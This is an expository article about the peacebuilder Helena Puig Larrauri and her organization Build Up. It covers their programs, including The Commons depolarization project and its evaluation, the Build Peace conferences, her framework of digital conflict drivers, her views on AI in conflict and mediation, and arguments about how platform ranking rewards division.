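# Helena Puig Larrauri and Build Up on digital technology, social media platforms and conflict

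## Build Up, its programs and the Build Peace conference

Helena Puig Larrauri is a Spanish peacebuilder who works on the role of digital technology in conflict. She is co-founder and strategy lead of Build Up, a non-profit that runs programs, does research and writes software for people who work on conflicts, from local activists to United Nations mediators. She studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford and public policy at Princeton. Ashoka, a network of social entrepreneurs, made her a fellow in 2018. According to its profile of her, *Helena Puig Larrauri* (2018), she joined the UN Development Programme in Sudan as an intern in 2008 and by 2009 was managing a peacebuilding program in the Nuba Mountains. While at the UN, she began using digital maps with local peacebuilders. She left in 2011 to work as a consultant, and in 2014 she founded Build Up with three colleagues. She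 is also Senior Advisor on Digital Technologies and Mediation to the UN Mediation Support Unit, where, according to Build Up, she assists envoys and other officials who lead talks.

### Some basic concepts

Peacebuilding is non-violent work, mostly by civil society, to reconcile groups and change the conditions that lead to violence. Peace here means more than the absence of fighting. Ashoka traces Puig Larrauri's view of peace to a slogan from Franco's Spain. In 1964 the dictatorship celebrated "25 years of peace", and its opponents answered that they did not want the peace of the graveyards. Her grandparents were fascists, and her parents were anti-fascist activists.

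Peacebuilders therefore do not try to abolish conflict. They distinguish destructive conflict, in which groups deny each other's dignity, from constructive conflict, in which opponents fight over an issue but still accept each other. A strike or a bitter election campaign can be constructive.

Polarization can similarly be issue-based or affective. Issue-based polarization is disagreement about policies or questions, and it need not be harmful. Affective polarization is growing dislike and distrust of people because of the group they belong to. Two neighbors who disagree completely about gun control but look after each other's children show issue-based polarization but not affective polarization.

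Not everyone agrees that reducing hostility between groups is the right goal. Hendrix (2022), in *Challenge Yields Experimental Interventions to Strengthen U.S. Democracy*, points out that ill feeling toward a group is natural if that group wants to take away your vote. This is a difficulty for Build Up, because a program that reduces hostility in general may also reduce the pressure to meet a just demand. In *The Commons* (2020), its evaluation of a program in the United States, Build Up argues that depolarization often strengthens activism, because a movement also needs people outside it to listen. It bases this claim on its own experience and provides no data.

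Puig Larrauri uses two more terms throughout her work. Conflict sensitivity means asking how an activity affects a conflict and changing the activity so that it does less harm and more good. For instance, an aid agency that hires all its drivers from one side of a land dispute may unintentionally worsen the dispute. A ranking algorithm is the software that determines which posts a social media user sees and in what order.

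### What Build Up does

Build Up is a non-profit registered in California, with staff in many countries. It runs as a collective whose core team members share ownership and financial risk. Build Up's *We transform conflict in the digital age* states that they set salaries according to need, not rank, experience or location. When Ashoka profiled the organization in 2018, Puig Larrauri and her team earned part of their salaries by consulting for the UN and large peacebuilding organizations, which also gave them access to local groups.

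The organization currently sorts its work into three program areas, named Inclusive Politics, Digital Conflict and Creative Peace.

Inclusive Politics covers elections, public consultations and opinion surveys. In Puntland, a region of Somalia, Build Up helped the electoral commission prepare the 2023 local elections, which Build Up's *Inclusive Politics* page calls Somalia's first by universal suffrage in 54 years. The work included a call center and a WhatsApp chatbot that explained to voters how the election worked. The surveys sometimes help show how much digital media matter in a conflict. Build Up's *Digital Harms in Somali Regions* reports that only 43% of the 1,800 people surveyed by Build Up and three partner organizations in six Somali districts used any media.

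Digital Conflict is the largest area. Its main project supports alliances of local organizations in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan. The alliances monitor hate speech, disinformation and online abuse of women, and publish their findings in monthly reports, with a separate series on Sudan. Build Up's *Digital Conflict* page also lists under this area the polarization footprint, a measure that ranks platforms, and Phoenix, a free tool for analyzing social media. The Global Centre for Pluralism's *Build Up* reports that a peacebuilding organization in Jordan has used Phoenix to sort posts from a hundred Facebook pages and Twitter accounts by type of author, sentiment and engagement, to see where it might intervene in arguments about religion and tradition.

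Creative Peace uses film, radio, theater and other arts. On the border between Sudan and South Sudan, Build Up taught women to make films about how cross-border agreements affected them. The women showed the films in the town of Majok and later to international donors. On its *Creative Peace* page, Build Up credits one film with the drilling of additional wells along the border, and Ashoka reports that the screenings led donors to adopt new priorities. Neither explains how the donors reached their decision, so the claim that the films influenced them rests on the word of Build Up and Ashoka, which supports Build Up.

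### The Commons: talking to strangers about politics

The Commons, the program Build Up has documented most fully, tried to reduce polarization among social media users in the United States. Build Up piloted it in 2017 with money from the City of The Hague and ran a larger version in 2019 with money from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. Its premise was that most Americans do not drive polarization but are affected by it, often without noticing.

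In an interview that YouMeWe republished, Puig Larrauri said the team looked for users who were beginning to get stuck in certain hashtags and accounts, and left aside people who start hate campaigns and their core followers. She favored talking to people over having their posts removed because she sees hate speech as a sign that something is wrong in a society. A platform that only deletes it, she said, is "burying the signal".

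In the pilot, software sent the opening message. Ashoka reports that 10% of more than 1,400 automated prompts drew a reply, and half of those who replied went on to a longer conversation, which is roughly 140 replies and 70 longer conversations. For 2019, Build Up dropped much of the automated posting, partly because of lessons from the pilot and partly because Facebook and Twitter had changed their rules for outside software. People instead wrote to the users the software found.

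Build Up began its search on Twitter (now X) with "seed" accounts, which belonged to politicians, media outlets and others at the center of US political talk. It gave each seed account an ideology score from 1 to 5, using voting records for members of Congress and a published media bias rating for the rest. It then looked for ordinary users, defined as people who followed a seed account, had retweeted one at least once, had 20 to 5,000 followers and had tweeted at least 100 times.

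Software also listed the hashtags that the seed accounts had used most in the previous two weeks. Build Up considered a hashtag a likely site of polarization if only people at the two ends of the ideology scale used it, and staff drew up a shortlist by hand. An ordinary user who posted a shortlisted hashtag became a "lead", and Build Up randomly assigned leads either to a group that facilitators would contact or to a control group that they would not. Hashtags are an indirect sign of polarization because they show which conversation a person has joined but very little about how that person regards the other side.

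A facilitator then received a link to the lead's tweet and replied publicly, usually with a question. If the person didn't answer, the facilitator did not follow up. If the person answered, the facilitator asked about their views and experiences and often shared some of their own. When a conversation went well, the facilitator ended it by recommending material on how to talk across political differences. The eight facilitators came from across the country and the political spectrum, except its extremes. Build Up writes in The New Modality's *How Do We Combat Polarization Online?* that it originally found its facilitators through personal and professional contacts. One facilitator asked a man what the hashtag #MAGA, for Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", meant to him. He answered and said the facilitator might be the first person in two years to ask.

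On Facebook, Build Up instead paid about $50 a week to show a post to adults in selected counties who often engaged with political content. Some of these counties had high partisan prejudice, and others leaned strongly to one party. Each post named a divisive topic and asked a question, and facilitators answered everyone who commented. Posts about immigration, gun control and Trump started the most conversations, and the conversations were worse when the posts were more provocative.

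Build Up ran six rounds between April and November 2019, with these results:

| | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | 4,161 tweets | 111 advertisements |
| Conversations | 1,064 | 1,058 |
| Average length (replies or comments) | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Cost per conversation | $4.70 | $9.68 |
| Ended with an invitation to further action | 709 | 367 |
| Person stopped responding | 262 | 291 |
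| Person responded negatively | 31 | 17 |

About one tweet in four led to a conversation, a much higher rate than in the pilot. Personal messages may have helped, but Build Up also changed its targeting and wording, so it is unclear from the figures why the rate improved. There were strikingly few negative responses for unsolicited messages about politics. On Facebook, though, Build Up lists outcomes for only 812 of the 1,058 conversations.

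The total of 2,122 conversations fell well short of the target of 6,000 to 7,000. The team lost several weeks to technical problems, and each facilitator managed at most 25 to 30 conversations a week, while the plan had assumed 40. Build Up also reports that about 500,000 people saw the opening prompts. That figure seems to be the sum of 293,914 Facebook impressions and an estimated 225,000 on Twitter. An impression is one display of a post, and one person may see a post several times, so the number of people was probably lower.

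There is less evidence that anyone changed. To analyze the fifth round on Twitter, Build Up mapped which seed accounts people retweeted. An algorithm sorted the map into five clusters, four on the left or center-left and one on the right. Build Up treated retweets within a cluster as a sign of group cohesion and retweets across clusters as a sign of understanding between groups. After the intervention, retweets across clusters generally rose among people the facilitators had contacted, while retweets within clusters rose in the control group. The pattern was reversed in the cluster around the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

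Random assignment makes this comparison stronger than those in most evaluations of such projects. But Build Up reports only the direction of the changes, without group sizes, the number of people who changed, or tests of whether chance could explain the results. It also states that the effect was clearest among people whose conversation ended with an invitation to act, but the detailed analysis in its annex is less favorable. Compared with people who had stopped responding, those invited to act retweeted more across clusters in only just over half of the pairings. They also retweeted more within their own cluster, which Build Up elsewhere treats as a possible sign of polarization. People who stay in a long, polite conversation may already differ from those who leave it. Retweets are also a weak proxy for affective polarization, because someone can share a rival's post and still despise the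 rival's supporters.

The Facebook work had no control group. Build Up posted a survey in the conversation threads and got 26 replies. Six said they had changed how they engage with people, but Build Up attaches no significance to the result. The facilitators' own accounts are more persuasive, though there were only eight. An outside researcher who interviewed facilitators found that some had become better at asking questions and more comfortable with people they disagreed with.

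The program was also hard to scale. Nearly 170 million people in the United States used Facebook in 2018. At the program's 2019 cost per conversation, talking once with each of 1% of them would require about $16 million in wages and advertising, excluding software, training and management. Build Up acknowledged that a program aimed at individual behavior leaves out institutions, media and political leaders.

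It nevertheless sought funding for at least 20,000 conversations around the 2020 presidential election. An earlier version of Build Up's *Digital Conflict* page dates the program from 2016 to 2021 and includes a version for the election and its aftermath. Build Up's *Resources and Publications* page lists evaluations of The Commons for 2017 and 2019 but none for the election version, so it is unclear whether the larger effort worked. Build Up also used the method in Kenya, where it and six public universities trained sixty students to intervene in arguments about politics, ethnicity and Covid-19 on their own feeds. According to Build Up's *The Commons* page, the program in the United States became a course, a playbook and a Facebook group for people who want to do this work themselves, and it added race to its focus on politics.

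### The Build Peace conference

Puig Larrauri launched the Build Peace conference in 2014, the same year she and her colleagues founded Build Up. The conference brings together peacebuilders, activists, technologists, academics, officials and artists, and Ashoka describes its emphasis on grassroots work as unusual in the field. It lasts three days and draws about 300 people. They come from more than 60 countries according to Build Up's *About Build Peace* page, and more than 75 according to its newer *Register & Contribute* page. Participants pay what they can.

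Each edition of the Build Peace conference has a new host and a theme connected to the place. Past hosts include Boston, Nicosia, Bogotá, Belfast and Nairobi, and one edition was held on both sides of the US-Mexico border, in San Diego and Tijuana. The Bertha Centre's *Build Peace Conference 2020* (2020) announced an edition on social justice and the pandemic, planned for Cape Town and online.

The 2025 conference, co-organized with the International Catalan Institute for Peace (ICIP), took place from 21 to 23 November in Santa Coloma de Gramenet, next to Barcelona. Its theme was "Towards a Pluriverse of Peace". The University of Waterloo's *Build Peace is coming to Waterloo!* (2025) reports 32 plenary speakers, 26 workshops and over 300 participants.

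The first day dealt with polarization and deliberation, and speakers called for platforms and algorithms that do not follow the usual corporate logic, according to ICIP's *Build Peace 2025* (2025). They also discussed monitoring hate speech and "prebunking", which means warning people about a false claim before they encounter it. The second day covered security and militarization in the context of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. On the third day, participants discussed how societies remember violence and authoritarian rule, including the Franco dictatorship.

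Puig Larrauri's session, on the second day, was about surveillance. ICIP's conference program, *Towards a Pluriverse of Peace* (2025), lists an O'odham leader who opposes surveillance on the US-Mexico border and an Indigenous leader from the Brazilian Amazon among the panelists. The organizers paired them to highlight the dilemma that states use drones and sensors to control people, while Indigenous communities use some of the same tools to guard their land and collect evidence for human rights courts. Build Up also scheduled a workshop on how EU policy might change the business incentives of social media platforms.

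Build Up and the Kindred Credit Union Centre for Peace Advancement scheduled the thirteenth Build Peace conference, the first in Canada, for 13 to 15 November 2026 in Waterloo, Ontario, with the theme "Enabling Encounters". The organizers asked for proposals on encounters between rural and urban people, between diasporas and their places of origin, and between "resisters" and "fixers", according to the University of Waterloo's *Enabling Encounters* (2026). They used "resisters" for people who respond to technology's role in conflict by mobilizing the public and pressing for policies that hinder it, and "fixers" for people who prefer to build solutions to particular problems. Build Up has done both kinds of work. With The Commons, it tried to change how people talked on Twitter and Facebook without changing the platforms themselves, while in its more recent policy work it presses for changes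 to platform design.

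## How digital technology and AI feed conflict

Many peacebuilders who took up digital tools in the 2000s and early 2010s thought technology was neutral. A messaging app can carry a call for calm or a call to attack, so they cared about who used it and why. Margot Wallström, then Sweden's foreign minister, took this view in 2015. Puig Larrauri and Morrison quote her in *Understanding Digital Conflict Drivers* (2022) as an example of the thinking they reject. Maude Morrison was at the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization in Geneva.

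Puig Larrauri and Morrison argue that digital technology now shapes how people experience reality. Suppose two neighbors from different ethnic groups learn about a clash in the next town, each from a feed that software has arranged to suit them. They may come away with incompatible accounts even though nobody set out to deceive them. An analyst who looks only for people misusing technology will miss this. Puig Larrauri and Morrison therefore want peacebuilders to treat technology as part of the context of a conflict, like the local economy or the courts.

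Puig Larrauri and Build Up do not think technology is inherently bad, and they accept that it can bring communities together as well as divide them. They leave cyberwarfare and weapons such as drones out of their analysis because they think these call for diplomacy more than for community peacebuilding.

### From uses for peace to drivers of conflict

The chapter's framework grew out of a more hopeful one. Kahl and Puig Larrauri (2013), in *Technology for Peacebuilding*, listed four things technology can do for a peacebuilding program: data processing, communication, gaming and engagement. Their example of data processing was a project in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo that turned text messages from trusted informants into maps of violent incidents. For communication, they cited an Israeli designer whose Facebook post grew into a campaign of friendly messages between Israelis and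 Iranians. In one of the games they described, the player is the Israeli or Palestinian leader and tries to broker peace. Engagement meant new ways for people to influence or take action in their communities, and they had more ideas for it than examples. They called much of the article "aspirational".

Kahl and Puig Larrauri wrote in 2013 that technologies "are not neutral". They mainly meant that some groups have better access than others, and that governments can use the same tools for surveillance. The 2022 chapter makes the stronger claim that technology can also divide people who have equal access and no bad intentions.

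For the chapter, Puig Larrauri and Morrison reused the 2013 list to ask how technology drives conflict. They don't explain how the two lists correspond, but communication seems to have become "strategic communications", data processing "data management" and engagement "networking". Gaming has no counterpart in the later list. Each of the three groups contains three digital conflict drivers, which are social causes of conflict that digital technology makes faster, wider or more precise.

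| Group | Driver | Meaning | Example from the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic communications | Hate speech | Attacking or demeaning someone as a member of a group | Social media figures, often living abroad, incited violence in South Sudan |
| | Misinformation | Spreading false information without meaning to deceive | A rape rumor on Facebook set off clashes that killed two people in Mandalay, Myanmar, in 2014 |
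| | Disinformation | Spreading false information in order to deceive | Networks run from abroad promoted Khalifa Haftar's army in Libya |
| Data management | Algorithmic profiling | Using personal data to choose what each user sees | YouTube recommendations drew an American college dropout toward the far right |
| | Deliberate targeting | Using data to aim messages or attacks at chosen people | A website published personal details of Hong Kong protesters |
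| | Surveillance | Collecting data about people in order to control them | Venezuela's government tied an identity card to welfare |
| Networking | Affective polarization | Growing dislike and distrust of people because of their group | Short, public exchanges reward people for taking sides |
| | Identity polarization | Building identities that fuel division | Users mock an opinion to mark themselves off from a group |
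| | Recruitment | Drawing people into violent groups | Extremists share videos of attacks |

The groups work together. Strategic communications supplies the divisive content, data management helps it reach the people most likely to respond, and networking makes those people more receptive to it. For instance, a false rumor might spread that herders have poisoned a well. A ranking algorithm shows the rumor to farmers who have clicked on similar stories, and a politician pays to show it to young men in two villages. In the comments, people who had no strong opinion of herders find they have to pick a side.

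Puig Larrauri and Morrison use the 1994 Rwandan genocide to show that this combination doesn't require digital technology. Hate speech was widespread, certain radio stations aimed messages at particular communities, and the resulting divisive identities fed the violence further. They admit that this simplifies the history, but conclude from it that digital technology worsens existing drivers of conflict and does not create new ones. That makes it harder to assess their claim that technology is "fundamentally altering" conflicts, because the difference must then lie in speed, reach and precision, which they do not measure.

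Only some of the nine drivers count against the view that technology is a neutral tool. Disinformation, deliberate targeting, surveillance and recruitment all involve someone who means to deceive, attack or control others, as a person who holds that view would expect. Algorithmic profiling is much better evidence for the chapter's argument, because it can push users apart even when none of them wants that. A defender of neutrality could reply that a company wrote the ranking algorithm and could write a different one, but they would then be conceding that the design matters, and Puig Larrauri's later policy work depends on that point.

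The list also mixes causes with effects. It includes affective polarization as a driver, but the chapter also describes it as a product of profiling and misinformation. Build Up's later work seems to separate the two. The UK Foreign Office commissioned Build Up's *How can we understand, analyze and address digital harm in conflict?* (2025), a review of how peacebuilders can track and respond to such harm. A summary by the consultancy ARK, *Understanding Digital Harms in Conflict, Why It Matters More Than Ever*, lists five means of harm: offensive cyber operations, control of networks, deception, covert influence campaigns and algorithmic amplification. The summary describes affective polarization as a result of these. The new list also includes hacking and internet shutdowns, so it covers some of the topics that the 2022 chapter left to diplomats.

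### The pyramid of drivers and responses

Puig Larrauri and Morrison also arrange the drivers in a four-level pyramid by how easily an observer can see them. They match each level with actions that peacebuilders, companies or governments can take.

The "signals", such as hate speech, recruitment and the open targeting of individuals, are at the top. Platforms respond mostly by removing posts. Civil society groups compile lists of hateful terms, help activists secure their accounts, or join hostile comment threads in groups to add facts and calmer opinions. The chapter also counts surveillance as a signal, which is odd because much surveillance is secret.

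The level just below the surface includes disinformation, covert targeting, the construction of divisive identities and "manufactured consensus", in which automated accounts repeat a claim until it looks like a common opinion. Volunteers in Lithuania who call themselves "elves" expose Russian disinformation after it appears. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue has tried to prevent disinformation by getting rivals to agree on limits. It helped broker a code of conduct for social media before Indonesia's local elections in 2020.

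The third level consists of misinformation, algorithmic profiling and affective polarization, which affect nearly every user. Responses include regulation, redesigned ranking algorithms and conversation programs such as The Commons. In Myanmar, a local organization ran a chatbot that let people send in a rumor and find out within hours whether it was true.

The roots of conflict are human communication, neurology and the ways people live together. The chapter offers little on how to address them, beyond suggesting that methods such as non-violent communication may help. It also leaves open how much technology changes the way people make decisions.

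The pyramid explains why Puig Larrauri considers removing hate speech insufficient. If a platform deletes a post calling a minority vermin, the readers who liked it still fear that minority, and the ranking algorithm still favors similar posts. The chapter adds that the speech moves to other platforms, where it is harder to find but no less powerful. It gives no data for this, and a post that moves to a smaller platform may well lose most of its audience. Removal can also matter a great deal when time is short, such as when someone publishes an activist's home address. Puig Larrauri and Morrison do call removal important, so they object to relying on it alone.

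The pyramid shows which drivers are hard to see, not how important they are, so a driver that is hard to see can also be minor.

### What a conflict-sensitive analysis asks

Organizations can apply these ideas by asking conflict-sensitivity questions before they use a technology. Kahl and Puig Larrauri proposed three checks in 2013. An organization should ask who can use the technology, since in many countries users are younger, richer and more urban than other people. It should ask whether taking part leads to anything, because people who send in reports and never hear back may become passive or resentful. It should also find out who could trace the messages, and tell participants about the risk.

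In the 2024 issue of its *Accord* series, the peacebuilding organization Conciliation Resources published advice that mediators should find out who in a conflict is already using digital technologies, how they are using them and with what effect. This includes looking at how gender affects access and use.

Suppose an organization wants to open a Facebook group for farmers and herders who are fighting over grazing land. If most herders have no smartphone, the group would mainly give farmers another place to complain. If armed men could read the list of members, joining might be dangerous. And if Facebook showed the angriest posts first, the group could make each side look more hostile than it is. The organization might then choose radio and meetings instead, or keep the group but hide its membership and have a moderator from each side.

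The low media use in Build Up's Somali survey shows why access matters, but coordination matters too. Kahl and Puig Larrauri report that during Kenya's 2010 referendum and 2013 elections, several organizations confused people and duplicated work by advertising competing text-message numbers for reporting trouble.

### AI as a driver of conflict

Puig Larrauri has published little about generative AI. Her main statements on it are a magazine essay from November 2025 and a podcast interview from March 2026. In November 2026 Build Up also published "hAIku", a short story that she and her colleague Julie Hawke wrote for a fiction contest.

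In *Peace in the Digital Age*, Puig Larrauri (2025) describes truth as a consensus that a society shares until someone constructively challenges it. She argues that truth has fragmented more than it has eroded, because social media has split this consensus among smaller groups, whose members believe people for who they are rather than for what they say.

She sees two particular risks from AI. One is that it will weaken journalism and research, which depend on work that machines can't do, such as interviewing witnesses. The other is that it will weaken deliberation. If officials ask an AI model what a community wants, without involving anyone from the community, they get an answer but nobody has listened, argued or compromised. She also expects AI companies to compete for attention as social media companies do. She thinks none of this is inevitable, because people can regulate these technologies,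 redesign them or stop using them.

In the interview in Conciliation Resources' *Peace in Action* (2026), Puig Larrauri describes a "narrative threat" from stories on social media that drive or amplify violence, and gives Nigeria, Kenya and Sudan as examples. She expects AI to make this worse because people think of AI as a technology that produces knowledge. Each party to a conflict may then believe that it holds the truth and refuse to change its position, which could prolong a war.

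This is plausible, but she offers no case in which AI had this effect. The effect probably depends on the system. A chatbot that agrees with whoever is asking would harden both sides' views, while one that gave both the same unwelcome answer might make them less certain. Her point about deliberation is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. Even a perfect forecast of what villagers would accept doesn't give them a part in the decision.

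### AI as a tool for peacebuilders

Puig Larrauri is nevertheless fairly optimistic about AI in peace processes. In the podcast, she says that official mediators often ask her about digital technology, "Can you make it go away?" They were used to excluding outside voices. Local peacemakers, she says, more often ask for help redesigning the technology.

Puig Larrauri is most enthusiastic about tools that let more people take part, such as software that can quickly interpret recordings of people giving their views in their own words. Build Up's *Digital Peacemaking* (2026) states that she has designed public consultations of this general kind using AI, and that Phoenix, Build Up's tool for analyzing social media, also uses AI. In the magazine issue that ICIP edited with Build Up, the former UN envoy Stephanie Williams describes online dialogues in Libya in which AI summarized what participants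 thought. Puig Larrauri writes that the summaries helped pressure Libyan politicians to acknowledge public opinion. She approves because people were still taking part, and the AI only condensed what they said.

Hawke makes a similar distinction. According to Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication, she suggests using AI to find patterns in ceasefire monitoring that people might miss, and to digest more public comments than a human team could read. She prefers the phrase "AI in the loop" to "humans in the loop" because she wants people to run the process and AI to assist. Build Up also works with peacebuilders to design classifiers, which are programs that label posts as, for example, hate speech. Local knowledge matters here because a word that is an insult in one conflict may be ordinary elsewhere.

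In March 2026, Build Up and Conciliation Resources were building an AI agent that answers questions using only the back catalog of *Accord*, which documents peace processes. Puig Larrauri said it would work in more than fifty languages and have a simpler version on WhatsApp. She expects mediators to trust it more than ChatGPT because editors have selected the material over 30 years. Limiting the sources should reduce errors, but the agent could still misstate what an article says or leave out an important qualification. Teresa Whitfield, who edited the 2024 issue, said in the same conversation that ChatGPT is most useful to people who already know the material well. The same may be true of the agent, because a mediator new to a conflict would be the least able to spot a mistake.

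The two organizations are also preparing an *Accord* issue on digital peacemaking, with Puig Larrauri as an editor. The issue is meant to cover how technology and AI affect conflict, how mediators use them, and how peacebuilders can influence their design and governance. She expects it to include a case from Israel and Palestine and probably one from Sudan. There is no sign that it has come out. Build Up called it "upcoming" in February 2026 and did not list it among the latest publications on its home page in November.

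*Structural dilemmas of peacetech* (2026), an article in the journal *Peacebuilding*, argues that early warnings often fail to produce effective action, and that peacebuilders depend on companies that control cloud services and satellite internet. Kahl and Puig Larrauri had already acknowledged in 2013 that there was little evidence of technology speeding up responses to conflict. AI can sort reports faster, but that won't help much if the police don't want to protect a village.

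### How well the framework holds up

The 2022 framework helps analysts avoid overlooking a driver of conflict, but it doesn't help them judge which driver matters most. Its evidence is mainly cases in which a rumor or campaign came before violence. After describing several, Puig Larrauri and Morrison write that the link between misinformation and violence "can no longer be disputed". The cases show that false rumors can set off violence, but they can't show how often this happens, because the chapter doesn't count the rumors that violence didn't follow. They also can't show how much of the violence would have happened anyway.

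Only 0.25% of Myanmar's population used the internet in 2010, but by 2016 more than a quarter did, and about 95% of those users were on Facebook. In 2016 and 2017 the army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and displaced nearly a million. Many observers blamed Facebook for making the public more intolerant and so more willing to accept the army's actions.

In *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (2025), the political scientists Samet, Arriola and Matanock report on their 2018 survey of a representative sample of 4,280 people across Myanmar's 14 states and regions. They asked whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of a different ethnicity or religion. Intolerance was high overall, but highest among the people who were least online. Among those who were online, people who used Facebook more often were no more intolerant than the rest.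 The army had also run similar campaigns against the Rohingya in 1978 and 1991–92, long before Facebook existed.

This is good evidence against the claim that Facebook users became more hateful than everyone else, but weaker evidence about how Facebook affected any particular person. The survey took place only once, after the violence. Facebook users were also younger, more urban and better educated, which Samet and colleagues suggest may explain their greater tolerance. The same people might have been even more tolerant without Facebook.

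The best reply on behalf of Puig Larrauri and Morrison is that online content also reaches people who are offline. They make this point about South Sudan, where few people have internet access but posts spread by word of mouth. If that happened in Myanmar, Facebook could have affected users and non-users alike, and comparing the two groups would miss the effect. A platform can also do harm without changing public attitudes. Samet and colleagues themselves think the danger probably lies more in how bad actors use platforms. Schissler (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, likewise criticizes most accounts of Facebook's role for looking only at content that portrays the Rohingya negatively. These replies show that the framework could still be right, but they don't confirm it. Confirming it would require something like a comparison of similar districts that got internet access at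 different times.

Hirblinger (2023) raises a different objection, to the whole idea of a "digital turn" in peacebuilding. In *When the digits don't add up*, he studied tweets about digital peacebuilding and found that they commonly treated the digital as a "driver" of conflict and gave causes such as poverty a marginal role. He argues that no clear line separates a digital age from an earlier one, and that people fight digitally and by other means in the same world. He also warns that spending on digital projects takes money away from other approaches. He wonders whether campaigns against online hate speech attract support because they are easier to carry out and measure than long-term work with the people in a conflict.

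Puig Larrauri and Morrison can agree with much of this, since they too write that online and offline conflict are no longer distinct and that the drivers of conflict are older than the internet. Tweets are also a poor guide to what peacebuilders do, because people use them largely to advertise their work. Hirblinger acknowledges that his sample covers a narrow professional group. But he goes too far in playing down what is new, because a ranking algorithm can show each user different content, whereas a radio station in 1994 sent every listener the same program.

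But his point about neglected causes also applies to the chapter. None of its nine drivers is about land, poverty or exclusion from power, and even the level of the pyramid called "the roots" leaves these out. The best defense is that the framework is only meant to supplement an ordinary conflict analysis, and ARK reports that Build Up's 2025 review recommends using it this way. An organization that used only the pyramid to analyze the dispute between farmers and herders could overlook who owns the well, even if it learned a lot about their Facebook group.

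## Why platforms are held responsible and what they are asked to change

The 2022 framework treats technology as part of the setting of a conflict, and a setting cannot be held responsible. But companies choose how their platforms work, and Puig Larrauri's later writing is largely about how to make them change those choices.

Peacebuilders use the term "conflict actor" for a person or organization that influences a conflict. Calling a platform a conflict actor could mean that parties to a conflict use it, that its design changes what they gain by dividing people, or that the company wants division. Puig Larrauri thinks that parties use platforms and that design often rewards them for dividing people, but she doesn't think that companies want division. In *Societal Divides as a Taxable Negative Externality of Digital Platforms* (2023), she describes division as a by-product of how platforms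 seek profit.

Puig Larrauri doesn't seem to call platforms conflict actors herself. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech research center at Columbia University, she, Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer use the term for people who pursue conflicts on platforms. Stray studies ranking algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, and Iyer has worked on crisis response at a platform. Iyer uses the term the same way in *How mediators and peacebuilders should work with social media companies*.

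Puig Larrauri doubts that division is itself profitable. In ICTworks' *Negative Externalities of Digital Platforms Should Be Taxed* (2023), she argues that polarizing posts are too small a share of all content to affect a platform's business much, and that they put off advertisers and invite regulation. Platforms profit from engagement, meaning clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Division is a by-product of engagement, as smoke is of manufacturing, and reducing it is expensive.

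Even if harm is an unintended by-product of a platform's design, a company that knows about the harm and keeps the design can be held responsible, because it can no longer claim ignorance. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive content was spreading furthest, and blamed a change that favored comments and reshares. Facebook's own analysts reportedly found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

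### How ranking rewards division

Suppose a radio station in a divided town posts both a report about a new well and an angry complaint that herders are stealing water. The complaint gets more comments, many from people who hate it, so a ranking algorithm that promotes posts likely to draw comments shows it to more people. The editor notices and writes more complaints, and so do rival stations, including those that would rather not.

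Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri combine this account of incentives with older theories of how conflicts escalate. As people see more hostility from another group, they come to expect it. Opinions on complicated disputes are reduced to signs of which side someone is on, moderates go quiet, and neutral people gradually join one of a few camps. In the interview that YouMeWe republished, Puig Larrauri describes Facebook conversations in northeast Iraq where users judged an opinion by whether an Arab or a Kurd had expressed it.

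Some of the essay's evidence for the incentive comes from publishers and politicians. Ben Sasse, a former US senator, wrote that celebrities who tried to stop provoking outrage returned to it when their audience figures collapsed. Facebook's internal experiments, known from leaks and reporting, are stronger evidence because they changed the algorithm. When Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political content, angry reactions to that content fell by more than half, while visits to the platform fell by only 0.18%. These experiments measured posts and reactions, but not how people felt about each other afterwards.

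Platform design also helps people who already want to divide others. With a few accounts, they can easily reach thousands of strangers without the social consequences they would face offline. During Kenya's 2022 election campaign, Build Up found a small group using the hashtag #liefesto to drown out conversation about a rival party. One of the essay's authors also saw a growing number of YouTube channels spreading disinformation and pro-military content about Myanmar. People in Cambodia and Vietnam with no stake in the conflict ran many of these channels for the advertising money, a particularly clear case of a platform paying for division without intending to.

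### Second thoughts about filter bubbles

In the 2022 chapter, Puig Larrauri and Morrison relied on the ideas that recommendations lead people down "rabbit holes" toward extreme views and that one-sided feeds keep groups apart. A year later, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri found little support for "filter bubbles" as a general cause of polarization. Social media gives most users a wider range of information than they would otherwise get, and many of the divisions on it are older than the platforms. Some studies that found rabbit holes on YouTube used software that, unlike real users, clicked at random.

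They allow for exceptions, since an average can hide a few people whom recommendations do help to radicalize, and these people may matter a great deal if they turn violent. But the change of view affects what a platform should do. The essay cites evidence that showing people more posts from the other side, which would help if bubbles were the main problem, usually has little effect and can make polarization worse. For example, seeing more insults from herders won't make a farmer like them any better.

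### What experiments on feeds have found

In 2023, researchers working with Meta published experiments they had run on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They gave some users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes measurably affected polarization, as Stray, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026).

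Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri reply that the experiments measured short-term effects on average users, whereas escalation is slow and often works through publishers, politicians and especially vulnerable people. Someone who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it and still votes for politicians who adapt to it. This argument is a good reason not to conclude from the null results that platforms play no part in escalation. It also makes the theory hard to test, because almost any null result from individual users would be compatible with it.

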